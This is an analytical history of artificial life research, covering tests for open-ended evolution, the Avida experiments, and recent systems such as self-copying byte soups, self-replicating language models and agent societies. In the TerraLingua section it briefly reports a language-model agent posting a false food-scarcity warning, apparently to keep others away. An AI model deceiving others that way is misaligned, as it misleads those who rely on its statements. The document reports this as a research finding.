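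Ecolab's food web limited its diversity. Its ecosystems settle near a point where the number of species is inversely proportional to the share of possible links between species that exist. In one later run, that share was about 8 divided by the number of species. With 100 species, about 8% of the possible links existed, and diversity could reach 200 only if the share fell to 4%. But mutation was as likely to add a link as to remove one, so the share did not fall.

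In *Diversity Evolution* (2002), Standish changed Ecolab's mutation rule so that new species tended to have fewer links than their parents, making them more specialised. Diversity then grew without any apparent limit, and Ecolab met the criterion for unbounded evolution. The change had a biological basis, since biologists usually regard specialisation as the normal direction of evolution. But Standish wrote the trend into the program, so the experiment showed that a trend towards specialisation was enough for Ecolab to pass the test, without showing that evolution would produce that trend.

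He also divided the world into four regions and unexpectedly found exponential growth in diversity at one rate of migration between them. That rate changed tenfold when the program moved species every 1,000 steps instead of every 100, so the effect may have come from the way he wrote the program.

By then Bedau had added a class to the test. In the four-class version that Standish used, the top class required unbounded diversity. Ecolab's specialists qualified for that class, but Geb would not have.

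### From one test to several kinds of open-endedness

In July 2015 researchers met in York for a workshop on open-ended evolution. Taylor, Bedau, Packard, Channon and colleagues reported in *Open-Ended Evolution* that there was still little agreement on definitions and measures.

One of the speakers, David Ackley, objected that a researcher has to choose the components before measuring them. When single cells first joined into animals, a new kind of individual appeared, and a researcher who had chosen to count cells could have missed it. Bedau, Snyder and Packard had described this weakness themselves in 1998 and called it the emergence problem. They thought such a large change would usually show up in the statistics for smaller components too.

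Channon pointed out that a program can easily produce new adaptations endlessly. If it breeds strings of bits and favours longer ones, every increase in length is a new adaptation. He therefore wanted evidence that adaptive success was also accumulating. Simon Hickinbotham asked whether the activity statistics simplified a system too much, but still thought improved statistics were the best way to compare systems rigorously.

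The workshop's main conclusion was that there are several kinds of open-ended evolution and no single correct definition. Its list included the continuing appearance of:

- new adaptations;
- new kinds of entities;
- major transitions, in which separate organisms combine into a larger one that reproduces as a whole;
- improvements in the ability to evolve;
- greater complexity, in organisms or in their interactions.

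The participants also distinguished these visible signs from the mechanisms that might cause them. A large population, for example, may be necessary for open-ended evolution, but it is not evidence of it.

Ackley's proposal was more careful about infinity than the 1998 definition. He proposed that a system should be indefinitely scalable, meaning that whenever it reaches a ceiling, more memory or space should raise the ceiling. Researchers can at least check this a few times. Some participants, including Simon McGregor, suggested assuming that artificial systems are unbounded until somebody finds a reason why not, because the systems may only need more time and room. No failed run would count against that assumption, which is also the drawback of Conway's prediction about a large enough board.

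Taylor and colleagues listed Geb as the first artificial life system to pass the 1998 test and the only one to pass Channon's stricter version. They credited only one other program, an ecosystem simulation by Pichler, with passing the 1998 test. They also included a long-running laboratory experiment on the bacterium *E. coli*, in which fitness has kept rising along a curve with no ceiling. The gains get smaller over time, so this growth would count as bounded under the 1998 formula.

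A workshop in Tokyo in 2018 led to a new list. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, reduced it to four kinds:

- interesting new kinds of entities and interactions;
- evolution of the ability to evolve;
- major transitions;
- semantic evolution, or change in what things mean, as when people put the labels on a website to new uses.

The authors could not agree on the best way to divide up the subject and expected others to replace their list. They admitted that the word "interesting" made the first category vague and subjective, but they kept it to exclude programs like one by Hintze, which produces new entities forever although all of them are statistically much the same.

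Packard and colleagues described one attempt to make "interesting" measurable. In a study of patents, Bedau and others counted a new group of inventions as interesting if a learning algorithm could detect it in the stream of data. The overview also reported that the complexity of Geb's most complex agents grows only as the logarithm of the size of the system, which the activity statistics do not capture. Each time both the length of the world and the maximum size of the neural networks double, complexity rises by the same fixed amount.

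### Refinement or a moved goal

In 1998 Bedau, Snyder and Packard offered their classes as "a feasible, objective, quantitative test of success". In 2019, after the program Geb had passed that test, Bedau, Packard and Channon helped write an overview whose first category depends on what somebody finds interesting. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that the field redefined its goal after a program reached it.

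The order of events and the researchers' behavior mostly count against the idea that they moved the goal to avoid admitting defeat. Bedau and colleagues described the emergence problem before any program had passed the test. Maley said that passing was not enough even though the model that had arguably passed was his own. Channon had the most to gain from accepting Geb's first result, but he called it inconclusive, made the test harder and ran Geb again. The York report kept Geb's pass on record.

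The changes up to 2006 are the easiest to defend as honest refinement, because Channon's new shadow corrected specific errors and Geb could have failed the revised test. By contrast, two people can look at the same run and disagree about whether it is "interesting", and no measurement would settle the matter. Dividing open-endedness into kinds also makes success easier to claim in one respect, since a program needs to show only one of them.

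Geb's results support a limited version of the strong claim. In most runs, new inherited rules kept appearing and selection kept preserving them for millions of steps, well beyond what chance would explain. Geb was truly evolving in that sense. The results are much weaker evidence that Geb could produce anything like the variety of life on Earth, because its diversity was bounded and nobody could say what most of its later agents were doing.

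### Measurement up to 2026

Researchers still disagree about the definition, according to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), but they have kept improving the measures. Channon's *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (2024) combines five methods of analysis into a single test for the first Tokyo category. Channon also named five challenges for the field. The last, which Channon called a grand challenge, is to make complexity grow at a faster order as a system gets larger, which Geb does not achieve.

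Activity counters are still in use. *Flow-Lenia* (2025) applies them to a cellular automaton whose patterns consist of a continuous substance with a fixed total amount. At every step, one version of the counter adds the amount of substance that carries a component, so the component's score keeps rising even if it only persists. In another version, which Hickinbotham helped develop, the score rises only while the component's share of the population is growing, so that a long period of stasis isn't mistaken for evolution.

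Other researchers have replaced the counters but kept the idea of a random control. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) compares runs with matched random ones. In one comparison using Flow-Lenia, the predicted difference appeared in nine of ten groups. If each group were equally likely to show it or its opposite, nine or more would show it about 1% of the time (11 in 1,024). That is reasonable evidence of a difference, but ten groups are too few to measure its size reliably, a limitation noted in the paper.

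*Genesis* (2026) sets separate thresholds for sustained and open-ended evolution. Its programs survive by meeting physical limits on energy and resources and are not scored on performance. A run counts as sustained if typically at least a tenth of the changes to its genomes last more than 500 generations. It counts as open-ended if its organisms also become steadily more complex, as measured by how hard their descriptions are to compress. *Genesis* reports that no experiment has yet met this second requirement. If one does, someone will still have to check what has evolved, because random noise is also hard to compress.

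## Avida and the turn to evolutionary biology

Critics still quote the biologist John Maynard Smith's phrase "fact-free science" against artificial life, but he usually aimed it at the wider study of complex systems, of which artificial life was one part. In the 1990s the best-known centre for this work was the Santa Fe Institute, whose researchers looked for general laws behind things as different as economies, immune systems and sandpiles.

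In March 1995 Maynard Smith reviewed a history of evolutionary theory for The New York Review of Books that predicted biologists would come to express evolution in the mathematics of complex systems. He wrote of this approach that "its devotees are practicing fact-free science", because a fact for them was at best the output of a simulation. In a debate with Stuart Kauffman, his former student who worked at Santa Fe, he complained that he could spend a week there without hearing a single fact. Kauffman replied, "Now that's a fact!", according to an institute bulletin that Harper (1996) copied to an e-mail list in *economic irreducible complexity*.

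The version about artificial life comes from the journalist John Horgan. His Scientific American article *From Complexity to Perplexity* (Horgan, 1995) reported that Maynard Smith had concluded that artificial life was "basically a fact-free science". Horgan supplied the subject, which is not in the quoted words. Maynard Smith may have meant artificial life in particular, but his other two remarks were about complexity research in general.

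Horgan's article is mostly about complexity research, but he also criticised artificial life by name. He thought it had produced more rhetoric than results, and that it relied on the bad argument that because simple rules can produce complicated patterns in a computer, simple rules must also lie behind the complicated patterns in the world. This does not follow, because different causes can produce similar patterns. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist who helped found the institute, told Horgan that too many of its modellers treated a program as a decent model of something in nature as soon as they noticed a resemblance. The science writer Carl Zimmer recalled that the article practically brought many complexity researchers to tears (Zimmer (2007), in *That Old Time Complexity*).

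The replies in Horgan's article conceded a good deal. Langton suggested that science might become less "linear" and more "poetic", though he was talking about rigour, not answering Maynard Smith directly. Kauffman shared the worry and said that at some point he could no longer tell artificial life's statements about the world from "really neat computer games". The economist Brian Arthur blamed journalists for 90% of the exaggeration about the institute. None of the three named an observation about living things that artificial life had explained.

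That was what Maynard Smith wanted. He had no objection to mathematics or computers, and in his review he praised Alan Turing's 1952 model of how chemicals could form regular patterns in an embryo. But he did not know which observations complex systems theory was meant to explain. To satisfy him, someone working with digital organisms would have to start from a question biologists were already asking.

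### How Avida differs from Tierra

Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and C. Titus Brown designed Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, taking Tierra as their starting point. Like Tierra's programs, Avida's copy themselves with occasional errors and locate positions in their own code by matching patterns.

In Tierra, any program could run another's code. Avida gives each program its own block of memory, which by default no other program can read or run. This makes experiments easier to interpret, but it also rules out the kinds of parasites and cheats that Ray found, which were the most interesting things that evolved in Tierra.

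In Avida, a researcher can also choose a set of computing tasks and give extra processor time to any program that performs them. A long program that performs a difficult task can then reproduce faster than a short one that only copies itself, which gives complicated programs the advantage that Ray thought they lacked in Tierra.

### The 2003 experiment

Darwin knew that organs such as the eye were a difficulty for his theory, because they are too complex to appear all at once. He argued that they evolved through many intermediate stages, but most of those stages have left no trace. In Avida, a researcher can keep a record of every ancestor. The microbiologist Richard Lenski, working with Ofria, Adami and the philosopher Robert Pennock, used this to follow the evolution of a complex ability from beginning to end. They published the results in Nature in 2003 as *The evolutionary origin of complex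 features*.

The ability was a logic function called EQU, for "equals". A program receives two strings of 32 bits and has to output a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Only one of the 26 instructions in Avida's language does any logic. It is called NAND, and it gives 0 where both inputs are 1 and gives 1 everywhere else. Programs have to build every other function out of it. EQU needs at least five NANDs, and one way to do it looks like this with strings of four bits:

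```
A                          1100
B                          1010
Line 1:  A NAND B          0111
Line 2:  A NAND line 1     1011
Line 3:  B NAND line 1     1101
Line 4:  line 2 NAND 3     0110
Line 5:  line 4 NAND 4     1001
```

Line 5 has a 1 in exactly the places where A and B agree, the first and the last. A program also needs instructions to read the inputs, move the intermediate results and output the answer. The shortest program for EQU the team could write had 19 instructions and could not copy itself.

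Avida rewarded nine functions, and the reward doubled with each additional NAND that a function required:

| Function | NANDs needed | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

A program could earn the reward for each function only once in its life, and the rewards multiplied together. A program that performed all nine functions therefore received 2²⁵ (about 33.5 million) times as much processor time as a program of the same length that performed none.

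Each population began with 3,600 copies of an ancestor 50 instructions long. Fifteen instructions copied the program, and the other 35 did nothing. The programs lived on a grid, where each new program replaced either its parent or one of the parent's eight neighbours. Copying errors changed about one instruction in 400, and each copy also had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. No single mutation could give the ancestor even the simplest function. Each run lasted nearly 16,000 generations, measured by the time the ancestor took to reproduce.

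| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row combines 36 environments, one for each way of leaving out one or two of the eight simpler functions, with ten populations in each. EQU evolved at least once in every environment, so no single simpler function or pair of them was essential. The difference between 46% and 34% could be due to chance.

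EQU never evolved in the 50 populations where it was the only function rewarded, although these populations tried more different programs on average than those rewarded for all nine functions (21.5 million against 12.2 million). Fifty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%, which is still far below the 46% in populations rewarded for all nine.

### What the lineages showed

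In one of the 23 successful populations, Lenski and colleagues traced the most common final program back to the ancestor through 344 steps, counting only the generations in which a program differed from its parent. EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 made the program reproduce faster, 48 had no effect and 18 were harmful.

Most of the harmful steps reduced a program's fitness by less than 3%, but two reduced it by more than half. One of these, at step 110, destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND, and the next mutation produced EQU. To test whether this was a coincidence, the team reversed the harmful mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, and the program lost that ability. In that program, EQU therefore depended on a mutation that had been highly damaging when it occurred.

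The team also replaced each of this program's 60 instructions with a blank, one at a time. Replacing any one of 35 left the program unable to perform EQU. The program had evolved gradually, although someone who saw only the finished version might think that impossible because it fails without any one of so many parts. Of the 35 instructions, 22 were also needed for simpler functions. Evolution had added 27 of the 35 to the ancestor's code, and 26 of those were already there before any program in the lineage performed EQU. The Panda's Thumb's *Avida in Discover Magazine* (2005) noted that creationists did not receive the work on Avida well.

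The 23 populations reached EQU by very different routes, in 51 to 721 steps. The experiment was a small version of Gould's replay of the tape of life. EQU evolved in nearly half the replays, as Dennett might have expected, but no two histories were alike, which was closer to Gould's view.

The biologists Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, a commentary on the experiment, were less surprised by the harmful mutations. They pointed out that some harmful mutations will spread by luck in a population of only 3,600, and that without sex a harmful mutation stays attached to any useful one that follows it. They also estimated how often a harmful mutation and a second one that rescues it will become established together:

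rate of pairs ≈ μ₁ × μ₂ ÷ s

μ₁ and μ₂ are the rates of the two mutations, and s is the share of fitness that the first one removes. The first mutation lasts about 1/s generations, and the second has to occur within that time. If the first halves fitness, it lasts about two generations. At Avida's rate of 0.0025 errors per instruction, the second occurs in time in about one case in 200. At one error per hundred million sites, roughly the human rate, it does so in about one case in 50 million. Evolution through sharply harmful mutations should therefore be much rarer in most organisms than in Avida, although Barton and Zuidema mention some real examples in RNA, where a change in one base is often followed by a change in the base it pairs with.

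### The objection that the designers chose the rewards

In Avida, people chose which abilities to reward. In *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, Tim Taylor (2014) objected that Lenski and colleagues had engineered the drive towards complexity into the environment by offering nine rewards that were progressively harder to obtain. He wanted to know how such a drive could arise within an evolving system, and he thought that most work with Avida studied how particular behaviours evolved instead. He also quoted Ray's 1991 warning that simulations with predefined fitness functions are "dead-ended, not alive".

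Ray's charge applies only partly to Avida. Its programs have to copy themselves, nobody picks out individuals to breed, and the effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the program. But the experiment rewarded only nine functions. In the lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced, every program from step 306 onwards performed all nine, which left no new task to reward. Like the programs bred to sort a list, this population could then only become more efficient at what it already did.

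Lenski and colleagues expected the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, since it explains complex features as modifications of simpler ones that were already useful. The populations in which only EQU earned a reward support their reply, because EQU did not evolve there, as the theory predicts when intermediate stages aren't useful.

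This is a good reply if the question is whether mutation and selection can build a complex ability when simpler ones are useful. It does not show how often such a series of useful stages occurs in nature, because in Avida the experimenters provided it. It also does not answer Taylor's complaint about open-ended evolution, which the 2003 paper did not claim to have produced.

### An instance of evolution

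Lenski and colleagues used the phrase "digital life" in passing but did not argue that their programs were alive. They acknowledged that digital and organic organisms differ in their genetics, metabolism and surroundings, but maintained that both undergo the same processes of reproduction, mutation, inheritance and competition. Pennock made the point more forcefully to Zimmer (2005), who was writing about Avida for Discover magazine: "Avida is not a simulation of evolution; it is an instance of it".

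The claim that Avida's programs evolve is easier to defend than Langton's claim about life, because evolution by natural selection, like chess, depends only on logical form. Dennett's definition, which Lenski and colleagues quoted, requires only replication, variation and differences in fitness. A critic has to reject that definition or deny that the programs really copy themselves. *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007) covers the more general question of when a model of something becomes another example of it, and includes Tierra and Avida among its cases.

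The idea that the programs might be alive persisted. Zimmer wrote that they were getting close to meeting the definition of biological life, and Pennock spoke of checking off the features that biologists required, with metabolism "maybe not quite yet". But in a passage that The Panda's Thumb reproduced, Pennock made the claim conditional, saying that the programs count as living if natural selection is central to the definition of life. Someone who thinks metabolism is essential can accept that statement and still deny that the programs are alive. In a letter to Discover, *The very model of evolution* (2005), a reader argued that organisms must metabolise before they can reproduce, let alone evolve, and complained that Avida matched the researchers' concept of evolution and not living things.

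If Avida's populations really evolve, its results are facts about evolving populations, which partly answers Maynard Smith. But the results may hold only for very unusual populations. A result from fruit flies may not hold for oak trees, and Avida's programs differ from both much more than flies and oaks differ from each other. The philosopher Huneman argues that artificial life simulations can offer only candidate explanations for patterns in nature, where any one causal process is always mixed with many others. On this view, the 2003 experiment shows one way complex organs could have evolved, but biologists need other evidence to show that they did evolve that way.

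### Use by biologists

Lenski was already running the long-term experiment on *E. coli* when he took up Avida, and he used the two together. *BIOCOMPLEXITY* (Lenski 2003), an annual report on a research grant, describes a project that combined bacterial and computational experiments to look for general principles in the evolution of complexity. Studying similar questions in bacteria and programs is one of the better ways to find out which results depend on the peculiarities of Avida.

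Researchers also used Avida to study questions that are hard to investigate in living things. In 2001 Claus Wilke and colleagues found that when mutation rates are high, programs that copy themselves more slowly but tolerate mutations better can drive out faster ones. They called this the "survival of the flattest". Jeff Clune and colleagues later used Avida to test ideas about how precisely altruists should direct their help. *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007) also lists long-term adaptation and ecological specialisation as subjects of study, and describes the ability to follow a population's entire family tree as an advantage of digital organisms.

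The work also attracted funding. Pennock's *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) lists a $25.3 million grant from the US National Science Foundation to BEACON, a centre for the study of evolution in action, for 2010 to 2015. The centre's subject was wider than Avida, so the grant is better evidence that the approach had become respectable than of what Avida itself contributed.

Barton and Zuidema wrote that artificial life too often ignored population genetics and game theory, and they included the 2003 experiment in this criticism. They argued that with a complete record of every ancestor, researchers should be able to predict how long a function like EQU takes to evolve. But they also thought biologists could gain something from artificial life. Population genetics can be used to calculate how a trait will spread once its effect on fitness is known, but it cannot determine which traits are possible.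 Programs like Avida can help because they generate traits that no one listed in advance.

Avida was a retreat from Ray's hopes for Tierra. Its designers blocked the interactions that had produced Tierra's surprises, and they supplied the pressure towards complexity themselves. The 2003 experiment also had a fixed target. *Cascade of Complexity* still described how evolution produces ever more complex organisms as poorly understood and hard to model. But the researchers who used Avida were mostly not trying to do what Ray had promised. They succeeded on their own narrower terms, because they took a question from Darwin, ran controlled experiments that could have proved them wrong, and got an answer that biologists thought worth arguing about.

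The last stable release of the research software dates from February 2014. Avida-ED, a simplified version for schools and universities, runs in a web browser and reached its third edition in October 2021. Students use it to observe mutation and selection, and Pennock and his colleagues have reported that it improves students' understanding of evolution.

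## The return of the claims since 2024

Tierra and Avida each started with a self-copying program that a person had written, so neither could show how copying begins. In 2024 researchers from Google and the University of Chicago reported that self-copying programs had appeared in a soup of random bytes. Other groups have since revived most of artificial life's older claims, often using language models as judges, inhabitants or organisms.

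### Self-copying programs from random bytes

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. They used a version of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language, that lets a program read and overwrite its own code. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. The computer never scored the programs. In each round, or epoch, it paired them at random, joined each pair into one string of 128 bytes, ran it and cut it in half again. Either half could overwrite part of the other while the string ran.

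One self-copier that appeared was a short loop that copies a byte, moves its reading position one place right and its writing position one place left, and repeats. The loop starts writing at the far end of the partner program, so the copy is backwards, but it still works because the code is a palindrome.

The researchers had no reliable way to recognise a self-copier directly, so they looked for its effect on the whole soup:

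high-order entropy = entropy of single bytes − compressed size per byte

Entropy here measures how varied the bytes are, and in a random soup it is about 8 bits per byte. Random data cannot be compressed, so the second term is also about 8 and the difference is close to zero. If copies of one program with 64 different bytes fill the soup, the entropy is 6 bits per byte, but the soup compresses to almost nothing, so the difference is nearly 6. A sudden rise in the difference means that copies of something have spread. The researchers also tagged every byte with its time and place of origin, which let them trace the first self-copier in one run to a single program at about epoch 2,355.

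They ran each of these versions 1,000 times:

| Version | Soups that self-copiers took over |
|---|---|
| Random start, 16,000 epochs | 40% |
| The same, with no mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings | About 50% |
| Random start, 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| Random start plus one hand-written self-copier, 128 epochs | 22% |

The short runs suggest that self-copiers were rarely present at the start, and the second row shows that mutation was not needed. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise "mostly due to self-modification" as programs interact. They called their systems "a new way of discovering and arriving at life", and equated life with the takeover by self-copying programs.

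They also reported a failure with SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, and a variant of it. The shortest self-copier they could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 in the variant. Neither produced a self-copier from a random start in billions of executions, although hand-written ones often took over. The difficulty resembles the one with Conway's large board, since a particular string of 25 bytes appears at a given place with probability 1 in 2²⁰⁰. Self-copiers seem to arise readily only where very short ones exist. One version of the language Forth allows a self-copier of a single byte, and almost every soup in it changed over within 1,000 epochs.

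### The 2026 retest

In July 2026 a Google team that included two of the original researchers weakened the conclusion about interaction. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, had built a direct detector. It runs a program beside random bytes, puts the resulting copy beside new random bytes, and repeats this for five generations in several parallel lines. A program passes if at least 48 of its 64 bytes reliably survive. The team could then time the first self-copier separately from the takeover, and compare the soup with methods in which programs never interact:

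| Method | Programs tested per self-copier |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5 million |
| New programs of uniformly random bytes | 29 million |
| New programs, half instructions and half inert bytes | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |
| Uniform mutation of 1 byte in 100 | 440 million |
| Mutation of 1 byte in 100, using the mixture with 64 | 990,000 |

The value 64 helps because programs are 64 bytes long, so it lines up the reading and writing positions at the same point in the two programs. Knierim and colleagues report that the best method has about a 25-fold advantage over the soup. Measured by the number of programs tested, the advantage is about 53-fold, so they seem to have counted interactions, each of which involves two programs.

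They concluded that interaction in this system "is not an unusually powerful search operator". The original claim holds in part. Interaction does help when nobody adjusts the odds, since uniform mutation needed almost 90 times as many programs as the soup did. But adjusting the odds only required noticing that instructions were rare and making them common.

The team also tested whether self-copiers have to be assembled from smaller pieces copied earlier. Blocking such combinations delayed the first self-copiers only slightly but stopped them from taking over. Interaction therefore matters mainly for spreading self-copiers, which is less surprising than the original claim that it creates them.

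### Searching for lifelike pictures

Artificial life researchers have usually chosen the rules of their worlds by intuition. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, gave part of this job to CLIP, a model that converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers, placing those with similar meanings close together. The group, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, MIT and elsewhere, used it for three kinds of search:

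- for a world whose pictures match a written prompt;
- for a world that keeps producing pictures unlike its own earlier ones;
- for a collection of worlds that look as different from one another as possible.

The second search covered every relative of the Game of Life. Each rule determines what happens to a live or a dead cell with anything from zero to eight live neighbours. That makes 18 cases with two possible outcomes each, or 2¹⁸ = 262,144 rules. At each moment, the program finds the earlier picture that CLIP rates as most similar to the present one, and the world scores well if the two are still quite different. The Game of Life came in the top 5%, which is reassuring but not very precise, since about 13,000 rules fall in that range.

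Kumar and colleagues reported "previously unseen" lifeforms and cellular automata that are "open-ended like Conway's Game of Life". The lifeforms are patterns that resemble cells or bacteria under a microscope, and nobody tested whether they reproduce or evolve. The score for open-endedness measures visual novelty over a limited run and does not require inheritance or adaptation. Any such automaton must eventually repeat itself on a finite grid.

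As a control, they replaced CLIP in the third search with another image model, DINOv2, or with a direct comparison of pixels. Judging by eye, they found CLIP slightly better than DINOv2 and both much better than pixels. This is fair evidence that the method finds pictures people consider different. In the search by prompt, the result is partly what somebody asked for. The prompts "one cell" and then "two cells" produced a rule under which a cell appears to divide, but the program had adjusted the rule until the pictures matched those words. In a follow-up, *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), the search still has targets, but a second model proposes each new one instead of a person.

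### Open-endedness as a requirement for superhuman AI

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, made a claim about AI in general. The group, at Google DeepMind, defined open-endedness by what an observer can predict. A system produces a series of things, such as designs or strategies, and the observer tries to forecast later ones from those already seen. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error at time t in predicting the thing that appears at time T. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

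- Novelty: for any t and T, there is a later T′ for which the expected ℓ(t, T′) is greater than the expected ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: for any T, the expected ℓ(t, T) falls as t increases.

Under this definition, there is always something later that is harder to predict, but watching for longer always helps the observer predict it. The definition excludes a television showing random noise, because once the observer has learned how the noise is distributed, nothing later is harder to predict. It also excludes a television that switches to arbitrary channels, because watching the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the later ones.

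The definition does, however, admit some dull systems. One is a running total of coin tosses, which rises by one for heads and falls by one for tails. The best forecast of a later total is the present total, and the expected squared error equals the number of tosses in between. After 10 tosses, this error is 10 for toss 20 and 20 for toss 30, so novelty holds. After 15 tosses, the error for toss 20 has fallen to 5, so learnability holds too. Hughes and colleagues could reply that the choice of error measure determines what their definition counts as interesting, and that an observer interested in discoveries would not measure error in coin totals. But the definition then depends on the observer's interests, as the first Tokyo category did.

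The argument that open-endedness is "an essential property" of superhuman AI starts from the idea that such an AI could, by definition, do a wide range of tasks better than any human. Human societies gain knowledge through open-ended invention, so a system that surpasses them must be capable of it too. This is persuasive if the tasks include making new discoveries indefinitely. But a system could surpass every human at a long, fixed list of tasks and then stop improving, and it is not obvious why it would not count as superhuman.

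Hughes and colleagues allow that a system can be open-ended for a limited time. They judge that AdA, an agent trained on billions of task variants in a simulated world, was open-ended for about a month before its novelty levelled off. They regard AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended but confined to one game. They do not consider language models trained on a fixed body of data open-ended, at least for an observer able to model that data. They think "only a few remaining steps" might be needed to change this, much as Farmer and Belin thought that only a few conceptual breakthroughs were missing.

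### Language models as organisms

*Self-Replicating Language Models*, by Arend Hintze, asks whether language models can themselves evolve. Hintze's main experiments used very small models that reproduce in a cycle:

1. A surrounding program gives the model the prompt "Let there be life!", and the model outputs a string of text that serves as its genome.
2. The surrounding program runs the string as code, which builds a new, untrained model.
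3. The code trains the new model to output the same string.
4. The surrounding program gives the new model the prompt, and the cycle starts again.

The cycle uses the string twice, as von Neumann's machine uses its description. A model chooses each character partly at random, and its mistakes are the mutations. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, which was 1,791 bytes long.

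Most mistakes broke the code. When Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores, all 20 of one mutant's offspring inherited a misspelling in a comment. In another experiment, 100 models that were descended from a deliberately poor copier competed for a fixed amount of computing. The share of exact copies among offspring rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations, mainly because two mutations spread through the population.

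A third lineage also carried a small controller for a game of catching some falling blocks and avoiding others. After 107 steps of selection, the controller played perfectly. For comparison, Hintze ran the same selection on the controller without a language model, and it improved about as fast. The experiment shows that a language model can carry and vary something that evolves, but it gives no reason to think that language models evolve especially well.

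Models that copied their numerical weights directly did worse. Most populations with the highest mutation rate died out. Twelve survived because a mutation turned the line of code that mutated the weights into a comment, so they copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving. This differs from how Tierra reached stasis, and organisms have no equivalent.

Hintze also tried a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which is small by current standards, and trained a new model on two billion tokens (word fragments) of Qwen's output. The new model learned to copy the genome almost exactly, but kept only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Reproducing large models this way is still far too expensive.

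Hintze concluded that "a language model can be a Darwinian replicator", and so can be alive if life is defined as the capacity for Darwinian evolution. The usual wording of that definition requires a chemical system, but Hintze dropped the word "chemical", as many in the field have. The result is well supported for the tiny models, although an AI system designed the first one.

### A society of agents with limited food

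In *TerraLingua* (2026), from the company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, language models inhabit a world and do not have to build their own successors. Each run starts with 20 agents on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. The agents need food and live for at most 100 steps. They can talk, steal energy and have offspring that inherit a slightly altered personality. They can also leave notes, which other agents can read and edit after the writer has died.

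The experiment had eight conditions, each with five runs of up to 3,000 steps. Agents shared energy, divided work and wrote rules. One posted a false warning that food was scarce in the south, apparently to keep others away. A separate language model, which the paper calls an AI Anthropologist, read the logs, scored each note's novelty and decided which earlier notes it had built on.

In the most useful control, agents could write notes but could not see existing ones. Their populations lasted longer, for 2,251 steps on average against 1,671 in the main condition, but their notes formed only short chains of descent. In the main condition, the longest chain averaged 175 notes. *TerraLingua* describes this as "open-ended, artifact-mediated cultural evolution". The control shows that shared notes affected how the agents behaved, since the groups of agents that could not see them also became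 smaller and more scattered. It is weaker evidence about cultural evolution, because a note can hardly build on others that its writer could not see.

None of the eight conditions was a neutral shadow, in which notes survive or disappear by chance. The runs were also short. Even 3,000 steps is only 30 full lifetimes, and many populations died out sooner. The agents had learned from human writing, which includes manifestos, rotas and rules for sharing food, so it is hard to say how much of their society emerged on the grid.

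### Conventions among communicating models

The same difficulty led to a direct dispute over a much simpler experiment. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a naming game, usually in groups of 24. Two players at a time each chose one of ten letters, gaining points if they matched and losing points if not. Each player could see only its own last five rounds, and its prompt did not mention a wider group.

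Whole groups nevertheless settled on one letter, by about the fifteenth round in three of the four models. The researchers called this "spontaneous emergence". They compared the results with a mathematical model of the game, which had predicted this kind of convergence. They also found that some letters won more often than others, even where single players showed no significant preference at the start. In experiments with two letters, players almost always repeated their choice after a match and switched after a mismatch. But their responses differed slightly when the two letters were swapped in an otherwise identical history, and this difference grew as they played one another.

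Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might be reproducing text about such games from their training data. They described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the right strategy, and many predicted that the group would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also said that a rule in the simulation's code made successful words more likely to succeed again.

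Ashery and colleagues' *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answered that recognising a game does not mean playing it from memory, and that the collective bias differs between models and is hard to explain by training data alone. Each side is right about part of the result. Knowing that people tend to repeat a successful choice could easily be enough to produce a convention, so convergence alone is weak evidence that models organise themselves as people do. But a player cannot predict from that knowledge which letter will win. The collective bias is therefore the better example of weak emergence, since the researchers had to run the group to find it.

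### Moltbook and its human operators

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents only, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, agents there appeared to have founded a religion about crustaceans, invented a private language and declared humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, called it one of the most incredible things of its kind.

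*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) collected the later checks and added a new one. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's 1.5 million claimed agents, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that a security hole let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

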